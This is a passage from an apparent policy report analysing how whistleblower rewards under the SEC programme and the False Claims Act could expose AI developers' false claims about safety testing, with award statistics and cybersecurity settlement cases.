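If the 216 cases in the earlier study were also only a third of all frauds, there were about 650 frauds, and employees publicly exposed 26 of them, or 4%. This rough figure leaves out employees who persuaded their managers to fix the problem before the public heard about it. But Dyck and colleagues doubt that many frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If they are right, most of the people who could have exposed a fraud said nothing in public. Rewards could therefore bring in many more reports, but employees' reasons for silence may also be too strong for a modest reward to overcome.

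### The fraud examiners' survey

Advocates of whistleblowing often cite much higher figures, many of which come from a survey that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, which suggests that employee tips uncovered about 24% of all the cases (55% of 43%).

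Most of these cases are very different from a company lying to the public. Occupational fraud means that people misuse their position to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Theft or misuse of the employer's assets featured in 90% of the cases, and false financial statements in only 6%. The median loss was $104,000. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know. A worker who reports a colleague for faking invoices is therefore helping the company, while one who reports that the company has exaggerated its safety testing is accusing the people who decide on promotions. The survey also includes only cases that fraud examiners chose to submit, so it omits frauds that were never investigated.

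One often repeated comparison, 40% against 16.5%, is sometimes presented as the shares of frauds uncovered by employees and by official watchdogs. Its exact origin is unclear, but the numbers resemble the usual gap between tips and internal audit in the ACFE survey. ACFE reports that tips have come first in every edition since 1996. If the survey is the source, the 40% includes tips from customers, suppliers and anonymous callers, and the 16.5% refers to the victim's own audit department. Neither number would then measure how often employees expose a company that deceives outsiders. The 17% from the class-action study is a much better guide to that.

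### From false accounts to skipped safety tests

Both bodies of evidence mostly concern financial fraud, and a company that falsifies its accounts creates records that can later expose it. Invoices have to match deliveries, and reported profits eventually have to turn into cash. If a developer falsely claims to have run a safety test, the claim may never be contradicted unless the model causes visible harm. False safety claims may well stay hidden more often than false accounts. The Andersen method can't settle whether they do. According to the paper that uses it, new auditors would not have exposed many failures to disclose facts outside the accounts, such as the price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's.

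The class-action study includes some less financial frauds. About 43% of its cases involved no restatement of accounts. In one, Ascend Communications announced that it would ship a faster modem before a competitor did, despite strong signs, including from its supplier, that it could not. A newspaper columnist exposed this false claim about technology. Going by the proportions in the 2009 draft, employees revealed about 10 (16%) of the 64 no-restatement cases that outsiders or employees exposed. That is almost the same as their share overall, so employees don't seem to need an accounting trail to expose a fraud.

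Employees could matter more at AI companies, because many of the others who usually uncover fraud would have little to work with. Auditors, analysts and short sellers revealed 39% of the 152 cases, but they work largely from financial figures and public information, which wouldn't show whether a team spent 300 hours testing a model or 60. An employee's report might then be the only one, which would raise employees' share of detected cases even if few cases were detected.

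Such a report may also be harder to confirm. An investigator can use logs to detect a shortened test, but if the developer never ran the test, there is no log, and the developer can say it ran the test and lost the file. The investigator would then have to look for indirect traces, such as computing bills, calendars and messages between the people who should have done the work.

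## The SEC whistleblower programme: its rules and its payment record

Most employees at the companies that Dyck and colleagues studied could expect no reward for exposing a fraud. Congress changed this in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the SEC to pay people whose reports of securities violations lead to large sanctions. By the end of September 2024 the SEC had awarded $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*. Beri and Baker propose a similar programme for AI developers, and the SEC programme's rules and results give some idea of what to expect from it.

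### From a tip to a claim

Suppose the engineer who holds the logs in the 300-hour case decides to tell the SEC that the safety report overstated the testing. Suppose also that the false figure misled investors in a way that breaks securities law, which is far from certain. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the engineer fills in a form on the SEC's website, answers "yes" to the questions about joining the whistleblower programme, and signs a declaration under penalty of perjury. Even an engineer who has already told a journalist or another agency must report directly to the SEC to be eligible for an award.

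The information must be original and given voluntarily. Under *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, a tip is voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC, Congress, another federal authority or a state attorney general asks the whistleblower about the same subject. If California's attorney general had already questioned an OpenAI engineer about the company's monitoring, the engineer would usually be too late to claim an SEC award for information about it.

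Original information comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and the SEC must not already have it from someone else. The whistleblower doesn't have to work for the company. An outsider can qualify by analysing public information, but the analysis has to show the SEC something that isn't apparent from the documents. Reasoning like Gallagher's inference about Deep Think might qualify if it exposed a securities violation.

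SEC staff read every tip and pass the promising ones to investigators. A tip is more likely to be passed on if it names the people involved, gives specific examples or points to documents that aren't public, such as the engineer's logs. After submitting a tip, the engineer may hear nothing for years, because the SEC generally won't say whether it has opened an investigation.

A tip can earn an award only if it leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million, either by prompting a new investigation or by contributing significantly to an existing one. A programme with the same threshold could pay nothing for a single violation of California's SB 53, for which the maximum fine is exactly $1 million. The SEC posts a notice of each qualifying action on its website, usually at the end of the month, and whistleblowers then have 90 days to claim. Investigators may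 alert a whistleblower they have worked with, but only as a courtesy, and a whistleblower who misses the notice can lose the award.

A group of SEC staff then recommends an award or a denial, and the whistleblower has 60 days to object before the five-member Commission decides. Whistleblowers can appeal a denial in court, but they cannot appeal the percentage awarded if it is within the permitted range.

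### How the SEC sets and pays an award

An award is 10–30% of the money the SEC collects, which can be much less than the amount ordered. If a court orders a developer to pay $50 million and the developer pays in full, the award is $5–15 million. If the SEC collects only $10 million, the award is $1–3 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses. The Commission granted an award but paid nothing, because it had collected nothing by the time of its decision.

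Under its rules, the SEC presumes that a whistleblower should receive the full 30% if that would be no more than $5 million, which corresponds to expected collections of up to about $16.7 million, and if the whistleblower has done nothing that would justify a reduction. This partly answers Givati's objection that percentage rewards encourage reporting least where fines are small.

In larger cases the SEC raises the percentage if the information was important, if the whistleblower gave investigators a lot of help, or if the case matters greatly to law enforcement. Using the company's internal reporting system can also raise it. The SEC lowers the percentage if the whistleblower took part in the violation, unreasonably delayed reporting it, or obstructed the company's reporting system. In fiscal year 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in or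 profited from the misconduct. The manager who approved the shorter schedule in the 300-hour case might therefore still claim a reduced award.

The reductions for delay give employees a reason not to wait for a colleague to speak first. They can also report together. In 2025 the SEC awarded more than $4.5 million to joint whistleblowers who exposed their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project.

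The SEC pays awards from its Investor Protection Fund, which it fills with sanctions paid by violators, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money each time it makes an award. The fund held about $362 million at the start of fiscal year 2025 and $319 million at the end. An AI programme could fund its awards the same way if its fines were large enough.

### Anonymous tips

A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous and still qualify for an award must hire a lawyer. The whistleblower signs a form under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who submits the information without the client's name. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires the lawyer to agree to hand over the signed form within seven days if the SEC asks for it. Requiring a lawyer probably also discourages some invented tips, because the lawyer has to make a formal certification and has a professional reputation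 to protect.

The SEC promises to protect the identity of named whistleblowers too, and doesn't disclose it in response to freedom of information requests. It may still have to reveal a name in court. If a whistleblower at an AI developer reports how long a test lasted, and only five people knew, withholding the name may not protect them much unless the SEC also requests records widely enough to hide its source.

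### Compliance staff and reports inside the company

The rules exclude some of the people most likely to know about a false process claim. Employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit generally can't receive awards, nor can people at outside firms hired to do that work or to investigate possible violations. Accountants generally can't be rewarded for reporting what they learn during legally required audits. Directors and officers usually can't be rewarded for reporting misconduct that someone else told them about, or that they learned of through the company's system for handling violations. These limits presumably exist because companies pay such people to find and fix problems, and a large award could tempt them to report the problems to the SEC instead.

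It is unclear how the limits would apply to AI safety staff. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities is probably not a compliance employee, but someone who checks whether the company followed its safety framework may well be. The exclusion could also cover an outside firm that Anthropic hired for the yearly review of its policy, even though the firm's staff would have seen the records that show whether a process claim is true.

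There are three exceptions. Excluded people can claim if they reasonably believe that:

- the SEC needs the information to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial injury to the "financial interest or property" of the company or its investors; or
- the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation, for instance by deleting test logs.

They can also claim an award once 120 days have passed since they reported the information to their supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If one of those people already knew, the 120 days start when the employee received the information.

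The first exception covers financial harm, so a compliance officer who feared that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground alone. The 120-day wait is also long for AI development, since a developer could release a model and start replacing it before the officer became eligible. A programme meant to prevent dangerous releases would need an exception for physical danger.

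Other employees don't have to report inside the company first, which fits Buccirossi and colleagues' advice against giving guilty managers a warning. But if they do, and then go to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the date of their internal report. Suppose the log engineer complains to the compliance department on 1 March, a colleague tells the SEC on 1 April, and the engineer tells the SEC on 1 June. The SEC will treat the engineer's information as if it had arrived on 1 March, before the colleague's.

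The engineer also gets credit for anything the company's own investigation uncovers and passes to the SEC. This makes reporting internally less risky, and could offset some of the decline in internal reporting that Iwasaki's model predicts when outside rewards are large. The rule can't help an employee who fears that a manager will fire them for complaining.

### Rule 21F-17 and confidentiality agreements

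A company could undermine the programme by making employees promise not to talk to the SEC. eCFR's *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" such communication, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. There is an exception for some information from legal work for a client. Once an employee has approached the SEC, the rule also lets SEC staff talk to them without asking the company's lawyers for permission, as FindLaw's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* shows.

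The SEC can bring a case over a confidentiality agreement without showing that it silenced anyone. *Overblown?* (2022), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the SEC's 2015 case against the engineering contractor KBR, whose confidentiality language could have been read as a ban on talking to the SEC. Nobody alleged that KBR had stopped an employee from doing so, but the company settled and changed the wording. The paper calls this approach aggressive. It makes sense if the aim is to protect reports, because an employee whom an agreement has frightened into silence is unlikely to come forward and prove it.

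KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. That penalty is too small to deter a large company by itself. It is also far below the $1 million threshold, so someone who reported only an unlawful agreement and whose report led to a similar penalty would receive no award. The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it wouldn't stop a company from using the same agreement against someone who warned an AI regulator about a breach of a safety framework. Whistleblowers did invoke the rule against OpenAI in a 2024 complaint about the company's employment agreements.

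### Awards from 2024 to 2026

The amount the SEC awards varies greatly from year to year. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives the figures for fiscal year 2026 from the report the SEC issued on 16 November. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | more than $255 million | about $5.4 million |
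| 2025 | 48 | more than $60 million | about $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | more than $158 million | about $2.4 million |

A single case can change a whole year's total. In 2024 two people shared about $98 million, the SEC reported at the time. Without that case, the 2024 total would have been about $157 million, almost the same as in 2026, so the low total in 2025 looks more unusual than the partial recovery that followed.

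The SEC also denied awards to 275 people in 2025. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculates that the SEC granted 15.6% of the awards it decided on that year, down from 34.5% in 2024. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become stingier. It may instead have cleared out more hopeless claims, since it issued 198 preliminary decisions under a streamlined procedure for simple denials. The published totals fit either explanation.

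The first quarter of fiscal year 2026 was a poor guide to the rest of the year. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided that quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. A government shutdown had closed the agency for part of the quarter, which may have delayed some awards. By 10 August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, according to Wang (2026) in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. That averages $3.5 million each, well above the 2025 figure, which is hard to reconcile with the article's title. Comparing Wang's and Smoak's totals suggests that the SEC made about 40 of the year's 65 awards in the last seven weeks.

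Very large awards also make the averages a poor guide to what a typical whistleblower receives. The ten largest in the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* range from $37 million to $279 million and total $848 million, almost two-fifths of the $2.2 billion awarded by September 2024. The other awards averaged about $3 million, and many must have been smaller.

### Years between the tip and the money

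Most of these awards provide little information about recent tips, because an investigation alone can take several years, according to *SEC Whistleblower Program* by Phillips & Cohen, another whistleblower law firm. The company may then fight the case in court, and SEC staff may not evaluate claims until every appeal is over. The 90 days for claims, the staff's recommendation, any objection and the Commission's decision then add more time.

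The SEC's accounts show that whistleblowers also wait to be paid after they are granted an award. The SEC paid whistleblowers $170 million in fiscal year 2025 but awarded only about $60 million. The amount it owed them fell by about $105 million over the year, so most of the money must have gone to people granted awards in earlier years. SEC staff recommended 82 awards in 2025, more than the 48 the Commission granted. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, saw "reason for cautious optimism", and awards did increase the following year.

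The delay makes a reward less valuable to someone deciding whether to report. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $10 million in five years' time is worth about $7.8 million today. Retaliation can begin much sooner, and an employee who loses their job in the first month can't live on an award that might come in the fifth year. In the 300-hour case, the developer would probably have replaced the model long before anyone received any money. The SEC can act on a tip before paying an award, but a new AI programme might go several years without a well-publicised award to show employees that reporting pays.

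### Rewards depend on enforcement

Whistleblowers get nothing if the SEC doesn't bring a case, however good their information is. Unlike the relator in a qui tam suit, an SEC whistleblower can't sue on the government's behalf. Congress has fixed the range for the share s in the earlier formula, but the chance of success p and the sanction F depend heavily on which cases the SEC pursues and how hard it pursues them.

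Those choices have recently become less favourable to whistleblowers. The SEC's workforce shrank by 17% in fiscal year 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026). But the agency received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In fiscal year 2026 it brought 22% fewer enforcement actions than in 2025, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*.

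The SEC (2026) counts 348 actions in fiscal 2026. Of these, 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people from certain market activities after an earlier conviction or order, which leaves 235 standalone cases. Courts and the SEC ordered $1.095 billion in monetary relief, but a court in a separate case had already deemed $235 million of that satisfied. If the SEC collected the remaining $860 million and paid whistleblowers the maximum 30% of it, the awards would total $258 million, roughly what it awarded in 2024. The real total will be much smaller because many cases don't involve a whistleblower. Related actions by other agencies can add to it.

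Awards more than doubled in the same year that enforcement fell. The long delay makes this unsurprising, since the 2026 awards came largely from cases that began years earlier. The smaller 2026 caseload will affect awards later, so the programme could look healthy for some time after new tips have become less likely to succeed.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argues that the number of actions and the size of the sanctions are "not the only or most telling measures" of enforcement. That is fair for the agency's work as a whole, since one serious fraud case can matter more than ten minor paperwork cases. But both numbers still matter to an employee deciding whether to risk a career by reporting. Enforcement may recover. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC leaders see the past year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that match their priorities.

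The SEC's list of priorities includes fraud and violations that compromise the integrity of company disclosures, which could cover a false AI safety claim. But its new working group on retail fraud concentrates on Ponzi schemes, impersonation scams and other threats to ordinary investors. An AI employee's tip about a false statement on 300 hours of testing might not seem urgent if the statement was made to professional investors who haven't lost any money.

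### What the tip and award totals measure

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025 and made 48 awards, or about 560 tips per award. This ratio is a poor estimate of a tip's chance of success, because the awards came from tips in earlier years and two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips. Without those 12,000, the ratio is about 310. Many of the other tips presumably came from people with no inside knowledge, and an engineer with dated logs should have much better odds than they do. These totals are not enough to tell whether those odds are near the 5% in the earlier worked example.

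The ratio is a better measure of how much sorting the staff must do. Even excluding tips from the two prolific tipsters, staff had about 15,000 to assess. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025, but most of the work is reading tips. Only 11% of the tips concerned corporate disclosures and finances, the category whistleblowers would probably choose for a false safety claim to investors. An AI office would cover far fewer companies and should receive fewer tips, but each might take longer to assess because staff would have to understand the evaluation before deciding whether the complaint made sense.

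The sums paid don't measure how much fraud the programme prevented. If a company abandons a false claim because it fears that an employee will report it, there is no sanction and no award, so a programme that deterred every fraud would pay nothing. A large total could mean that whistleblowers are exposing more fraud or that companies are committing more of it. To measure deterrence, researchers have to compare how companies behave with and without rewards for whistleblowers.

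Not every award represents a fraud that the SEC would otherwise have missed. One whistleblower in the 2025 report received about $2 million for a tip that opened an investigation into an ongoing fraud, while others shared about $12 million for helping to expand the scope of an investigation. The second group's help was evidently valuable to the SEC, but some of that value came from strengthening a case against a company that investigators might have pursued anyway.

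## The False Claims Act and false statements about security procedures

Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue without depending on an agency to bring the case. The Act has also produced the closest precedent for cases about false statements about a company's procedures. Since 2022, several government contractors have paid to settle allegations that they misdescribed their cybersecurity, after employees who knew the real procedures sued them.

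### How a qui tam suit works

The Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. An invoice for real work can be a false claim if the contractor lied about meeting the contract's conditions.

Suppose a federal agency pays $10 million for an AI model under a contract that requires 300 hours of testing. The developer certifies that it did the testing, but the engineer who keeps the test logs knows it did only 60 hours. The engineer becomes a relator by filing a complaint in court under seal, which means only the government gets a copy. The seal lasts 60 days, but the court can extend it while the government investigates and decides whether to join the case, as Judge Don Willett (2026) explains in an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

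If the government joins, it runs the case and the relator gets 15–25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the relator can continue alone and get 25–30%. A defendant that loses owes three times the government's loss, a penalty for each false claim, and the relator's reasonable legal costs. If the court put the loss at the full $10 million, the damages would be $30 million. The relator would get $4.5–7.5 million of that if the government joined, or $7.5–9 million if it declined. But the developer would argue that the model worked as well as promised, and that the government had therefore lost little or nothing.

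The seal hides the suit from the employer only temporarily. A former Raytheon manager sued the company as "Doe", but the Justice Department published his name when it announced the settlement. The SEC better protects people who need to stay anonymous.

The relator's right to go on alone is also limited, because the government can later join a suit it declined, if it shows good cause, and then dismiss it over the relator's objections. Brook Jackson, who worked for a company called Ventavia that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, sued over the scientific integrity of those trials. The government declined to join at first, but later did so and had the suit dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be very burdensome to litigate. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026.

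Jackson's suit was about how a company had tested a product, so it is closer to a suit over a false AI safety claim than most suits under the Act are. Her claims may well have been weak. But a government that depended on a developer's model might also want to end a strong suit about how the model was tested.

### Suits, recoveries and payments

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Settlements and judgments in qui tam suits, many of them filed years earlier, totaled more than $5.3 billion. Relators received $330 million, over five times what the SEC awarded its whistleblowers that year.

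The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* separates the suits that the government joined or otherwise pursued from those it declined. The table adds up its annual figures.

| Fiscal years | Recovered in joined suits | Recovered in declined suits | Declined suits' part of the total | Relators' share, joined | Relators' share, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2014 | $30.8 billion | $1.1 billion | 3.6% | 16.2% | 22.4% |
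| 2015–2024 | $19.2 billion | $4.4 billion | 18.7% | 17.3% | 24.1% |
| 2025 | $3.1 billion | $2.3 billion | 42.9% | 9.4% | 1.9% |

The department doesn't report how many suits it joined, but if it joined a quarter of the 18,253 filed since 1986, the average joined suit brought in about $11.6 million and the average declined suit about $0.6 million. Most declined suits may be weak, but some of that gap must come from the government choosing large cases and then assigning its own investigators to them. Relators may also drop a good suit after the government declines, because their lawyers can't afford years of litigation without help.

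The rise after 2014 is good evidence that the government turns down some strong suits. However, *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from TAF Coalition, a group that promotes whistleblower suits, attributes much of the 2025 figure to two judgments still on appeal: $1.6 billion against Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark. Without them, declined suits brought in about $0.4 billion, which is fairly normal for recent years.

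Those appeals also explain why relators in declined suits received so little in 2025, since the government pays a share only of money it has collected. They don't explain the drop to 9.4% in joined suits. Some of those settlements probably included money for misconduct the relators hadn't reported, and the government owes them no share of that money.

Since 1986, relators have received an average of about $546,000 for every suit filed, including those that failed. For suits in which the Defense Department was the main agency affected, the average is about $439,000. Both are close to the $0.5 million expected reward in the earlier worked example. The averages are rough because a few very large cases raise them, some suits are still pending, and relators often have to share the money with each other and their lawyers.

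The number of new suits has more than doubled since 2021, when relators filed 598. TAF Coalition reports that the Justice Department seems to credit the increase to "data miners", who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. The coalition says almost all of the latest rise came from outside health care and defence, though by the department's figures the share was about 70%. Data miners who can find a suspicious loan or a strange pattern of bills would have a hard time finding out how long a company tested a model.

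Cases about security procedures still account for a small share of False Claims Act recoveries. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts cybersecurity settlements at more than $52 million, three times the previous year's amount but less than 1% of all recoveries.

### Contractors that misdescribed their security

The Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a published list of security controls and to report a score, up to 110, for how fully they comply. The department mostly has to trust these reports, much as the public has to trust an AI developer's account of its tests.

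The following six settlements all began with qui tam suits. None included a finding of liability, so the accounts of what the companies and universities did are allegations.

| Defendant and year | Relator's job there | Settlement | Relator's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | Senior director of cybersecurity, compliance and controls | $9 million | $2.61 million (29%) |
| Penn State, 2024 | Chief information officer of a research laboratory | $1.25 million | $250,000 (20%) |
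| MORSECORP, 2025 | Head of security | $4.6 million | $851,000 (18.5%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | Director of engineering | $8.4 million | $1.512 million (18%) |
| Illumina, 2025 | Director for platform management | $9.8 million | $1.9 million (19%) |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | Two senior members of the cybersecurity compliance team | $875,000 | $201,250 (23%) |

The Georgia Tech case most resembles the 300-hour example. In December 2020 the university and its contracting affiliate reported a campus-wide score of 98 to the Defense Department. But according to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the campus had no single computer system to score, and the 98 described a "fictitious" environment that held none of the sensitive data. Similarly, the developer in the 300-hour example tested a version of the model that it never released.

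According to the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, a Georgia Tech laboratory doing cyber-defence research ran no antivirus software on its machines until December 2021. The professor in charge didn't want it, and the university approved the refusal against its own policies. An outsider could not have learned this from the score, but the relators, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, had worked on compliance with the rules at issue.

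MORSECORP, a small defence contractor, is a simpler case of a false score. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant told it the following year that the true score was −142, but it left the 104 in place for almost another year. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the relator, Kevin Berich, as the company's head of security.

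Penn State disclosed in its scores that some controls were missing, but it allegedly misstated when it would fix them and then didn't carry out its plans to do so, according to the Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it promised a government customer a safeguard by a certain date with no real plan to build it.

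For work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts, Raytheon used an internal system that had no security plan, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. Branson Fowler, a director of engineering, was well placed to know that. Nightwing, which bought the business after the alleged misconduct had ended, was also a party to the settlement.

Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, allegedly told federal customers that its software met international and US security standards when it didn't. In *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the Justice Department also accuses the company of giving too few resources to the people and systems responsible for product security. Erica Lenore, the relator, had managed products already on the market.

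Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, is the only one of the six companies whose relator had to litigate without the government. Brian Markus joined the company in 2014 to run its cybersecurity and sued in 2015. FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022) reports his allegation that Aerojet told the government about hacking attempts but not that the targeted systems fell short of the minimum standards. The company settled on the second day of trial, according to the Justice Department's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million* (2022).

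None of these cases depended on a hacker stealing anything. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* reports that in the Illumina settlement, the government called the claims for payment false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred". This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the Act against false AI safety claims, because they don't have to wait for a disaster.

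A case may still settle for less if there was no breach. Crowell & Moring's *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin'* (2024) notes that the Penn State agreement, unlike most others of its kind, doesn't mention restitution, and suggests that the government may have struggled to prove a loss. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Georgia Tech's affiliate counts half of the $875,000 as restitution, so the affiliate paid twice the agreed loss instead of three times. At least one contractor has since paid more. Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026) reports that ILC Dover, an aerospace company, settled for $13 million in November 2026 without admitting liability.

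All seven relators had senior or specialist jobs, and at least four had worked directly on security. The False Claims Act has no equivalent of the SEC's limits on awards to compliance staff, so employees whose job is to check whether their company follows its procedures can receive awards. At an AI developer, these employees might be the only ones who know both what a safety framework requires and what the company did.

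The payments were modest for people with careers like these. Only Markus and Lenore received more than $1.8 million, the expected loss from retaliation in the earlier worked example. If Craig and Koza split their payment equally, each got about $100,000 three years after they sued, and Markus waited almost seven years for his payment. These six suits all succeeded, but nobody publishes a list of the security suits that relators dropped or of those still under seal, so the settlements don't show how likely a relator is to be paid.

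### When a false statement matters enough

A false statement breaks the Act only if it is material. The Supreme Court explained the test for materiality in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), which concerned a Massachusetts clinic that had given a teenager mental health treatment before she died. Many of the staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, using codes for particular services and types of staff.

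The Court decided that such bills could be false even though they didn't mention licences, because the codes were misleading about who had provided the treatment. But the violation must also be material, a standard the Court called "demanding". A court has to ask how the violation would have affected the agency's decision to pay. A contract that labels a rule as a condition of payment helps the relator but isn't decisive. If the agency knew about the violation and paid in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the violation wasn't material.

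The security cases show how both sides can use this test. Georgia Tech had to submit a score before it could receive its contracts, which suggests that the score mattered. But Penn State reported scores that showed missing controls and still did the work, so a contractor could argue that the Defense Department required a score but wasn't very concerned about how high it was. Aerojet argued that the government already knew the company fell short. A judge let the case continue in 2019 because Markus alleged that Aerojet had disclosed only part of the problem. All six defendants settled, so no court made a final ruling on materiality.

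An AI developer could make Aerojet's argument if an agency kept buying its model after learning that the tests were shorter than promised. The agency's payments would weaken the relator's case even if it had a good reason to keep buying, such as having no substitute. An employee who complains to the agency first, hoping for a quiet correction, could therefore harm a later suit.

### What the company has to know

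The relator must also show that the company acted knowingly, rather than making an honest mistake. Acting knowingly includes deliberately avoiding the truth and recklessly ignoring a serious risk that the statement is false.

The Supreme Court considered ambiguous rules in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). SuperValu's pharmacies sold many drugs at a discount but reported higher prices to government health programmes, which asked for the "usual and customary" price. A lower court had ruled for the company because that phrase could reasonably mean the higher price, whatever its managers thought at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach, holding that the test is what the company believed when it submitted the claim and that an interpretation its lawyers find later is no defence.

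This makes insiders more valuable. OpenAI answered its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its framework ambiguous. If a contractor gave the same answer in a False Claims Act case, the court would want to know how the contractor's staff had read the text before the release. An employee might have a message in which a manager wrote, "We're supposed to do this and we haven't," while an outsider would have only the text. If the messages showed that everyone had sincerely read the promise as not requiring the skipped step, the suit should fail.

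Vague promises make it harder to prove that a statement was false, that it mattered to the agency, and that the developer knew it was false. Suppose a developer tells an agency that it "tests its models rigorously" and spends sixty hours testing. Sixty hours might count as rigorous, so the statement may not be false. The agency never said how much testing it wanted, so the relator can't easily show that the agency would have refused to pay. The managers may also believe that they were rigorous. If the developer had instead promised 300 hours on the released version, the relator could use the logs to prove the promise false, and the manager who approved the shorter schedule could hardly deny knowing. The relator would still have to show that the difference mattered to the agency's decision to pay.

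The security cases avoided much of this difficulty because the government had written a list of controls and a scoring method. Contractors could still dispute some items, but whether a laptop had antivirus software was a simple question of fact. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, which gives them more room to make promises that no one can prove they broke.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam suits

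A relator's right to sue could also disappear. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, ruled that the qui tam provisions were unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had brought the case, accusing her employer and others of exaggerating patients' illnesses to get more money from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

Mizelle reasoned that a relator uses the power of the United States by choosing whom to sue, deciding which claims to make, and seeking penalties for the Treasury. In her view, people with that much federal power are "officers of the United States", whom the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint, but relators appoint themselves. The ruling followed a 2023 dissent in which Justice Clarence Thomas placed qui tam suits in a "constitutional Twilight Zone". Other district courts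 didn't adopt Mizelle's view, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Battle Continues*.

Zafirov and the government replied that a relator holds no office. The Eleventh Circuit agreed on 1 September 2026 and threw out the ruling. It held that an officer must have a "continuing position established by law", according to King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Do Not Violate the Appointments* (2026). A prosecutor's post remains for someone else to fill when the prosecutor resigns, whereas a relator's role begins and ends with one lawsuit.

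The harder question is whether private people can enforce federal law on the president's behalf. The defendants say they can't, because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. The Eleventh Circuit sent this argument back to the district court. Its decision offers little guidance because it did not address whether the government has enough control over relators, as Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* points out.

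Relators' lawyers can use the Jackson case to argue that the president remains in charge of False Claims Act suits. Willett's opinion describes the claims as "the Government's to control", and the government ended Jackson's suit. Making it easier for the government to stop a relator strengthens that argument, but it also makes the relator's right to continue alone less valuable.

Three Supreme Court justices have invited a case on whether the qui tam provisions are constitutional, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that other challenges were pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits in September 2026. A decision against relators would probably most affect suits the government has declined to join, because the government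 does not run them. It would not threaten a programme like the SEC's, in which the agency brings every case.

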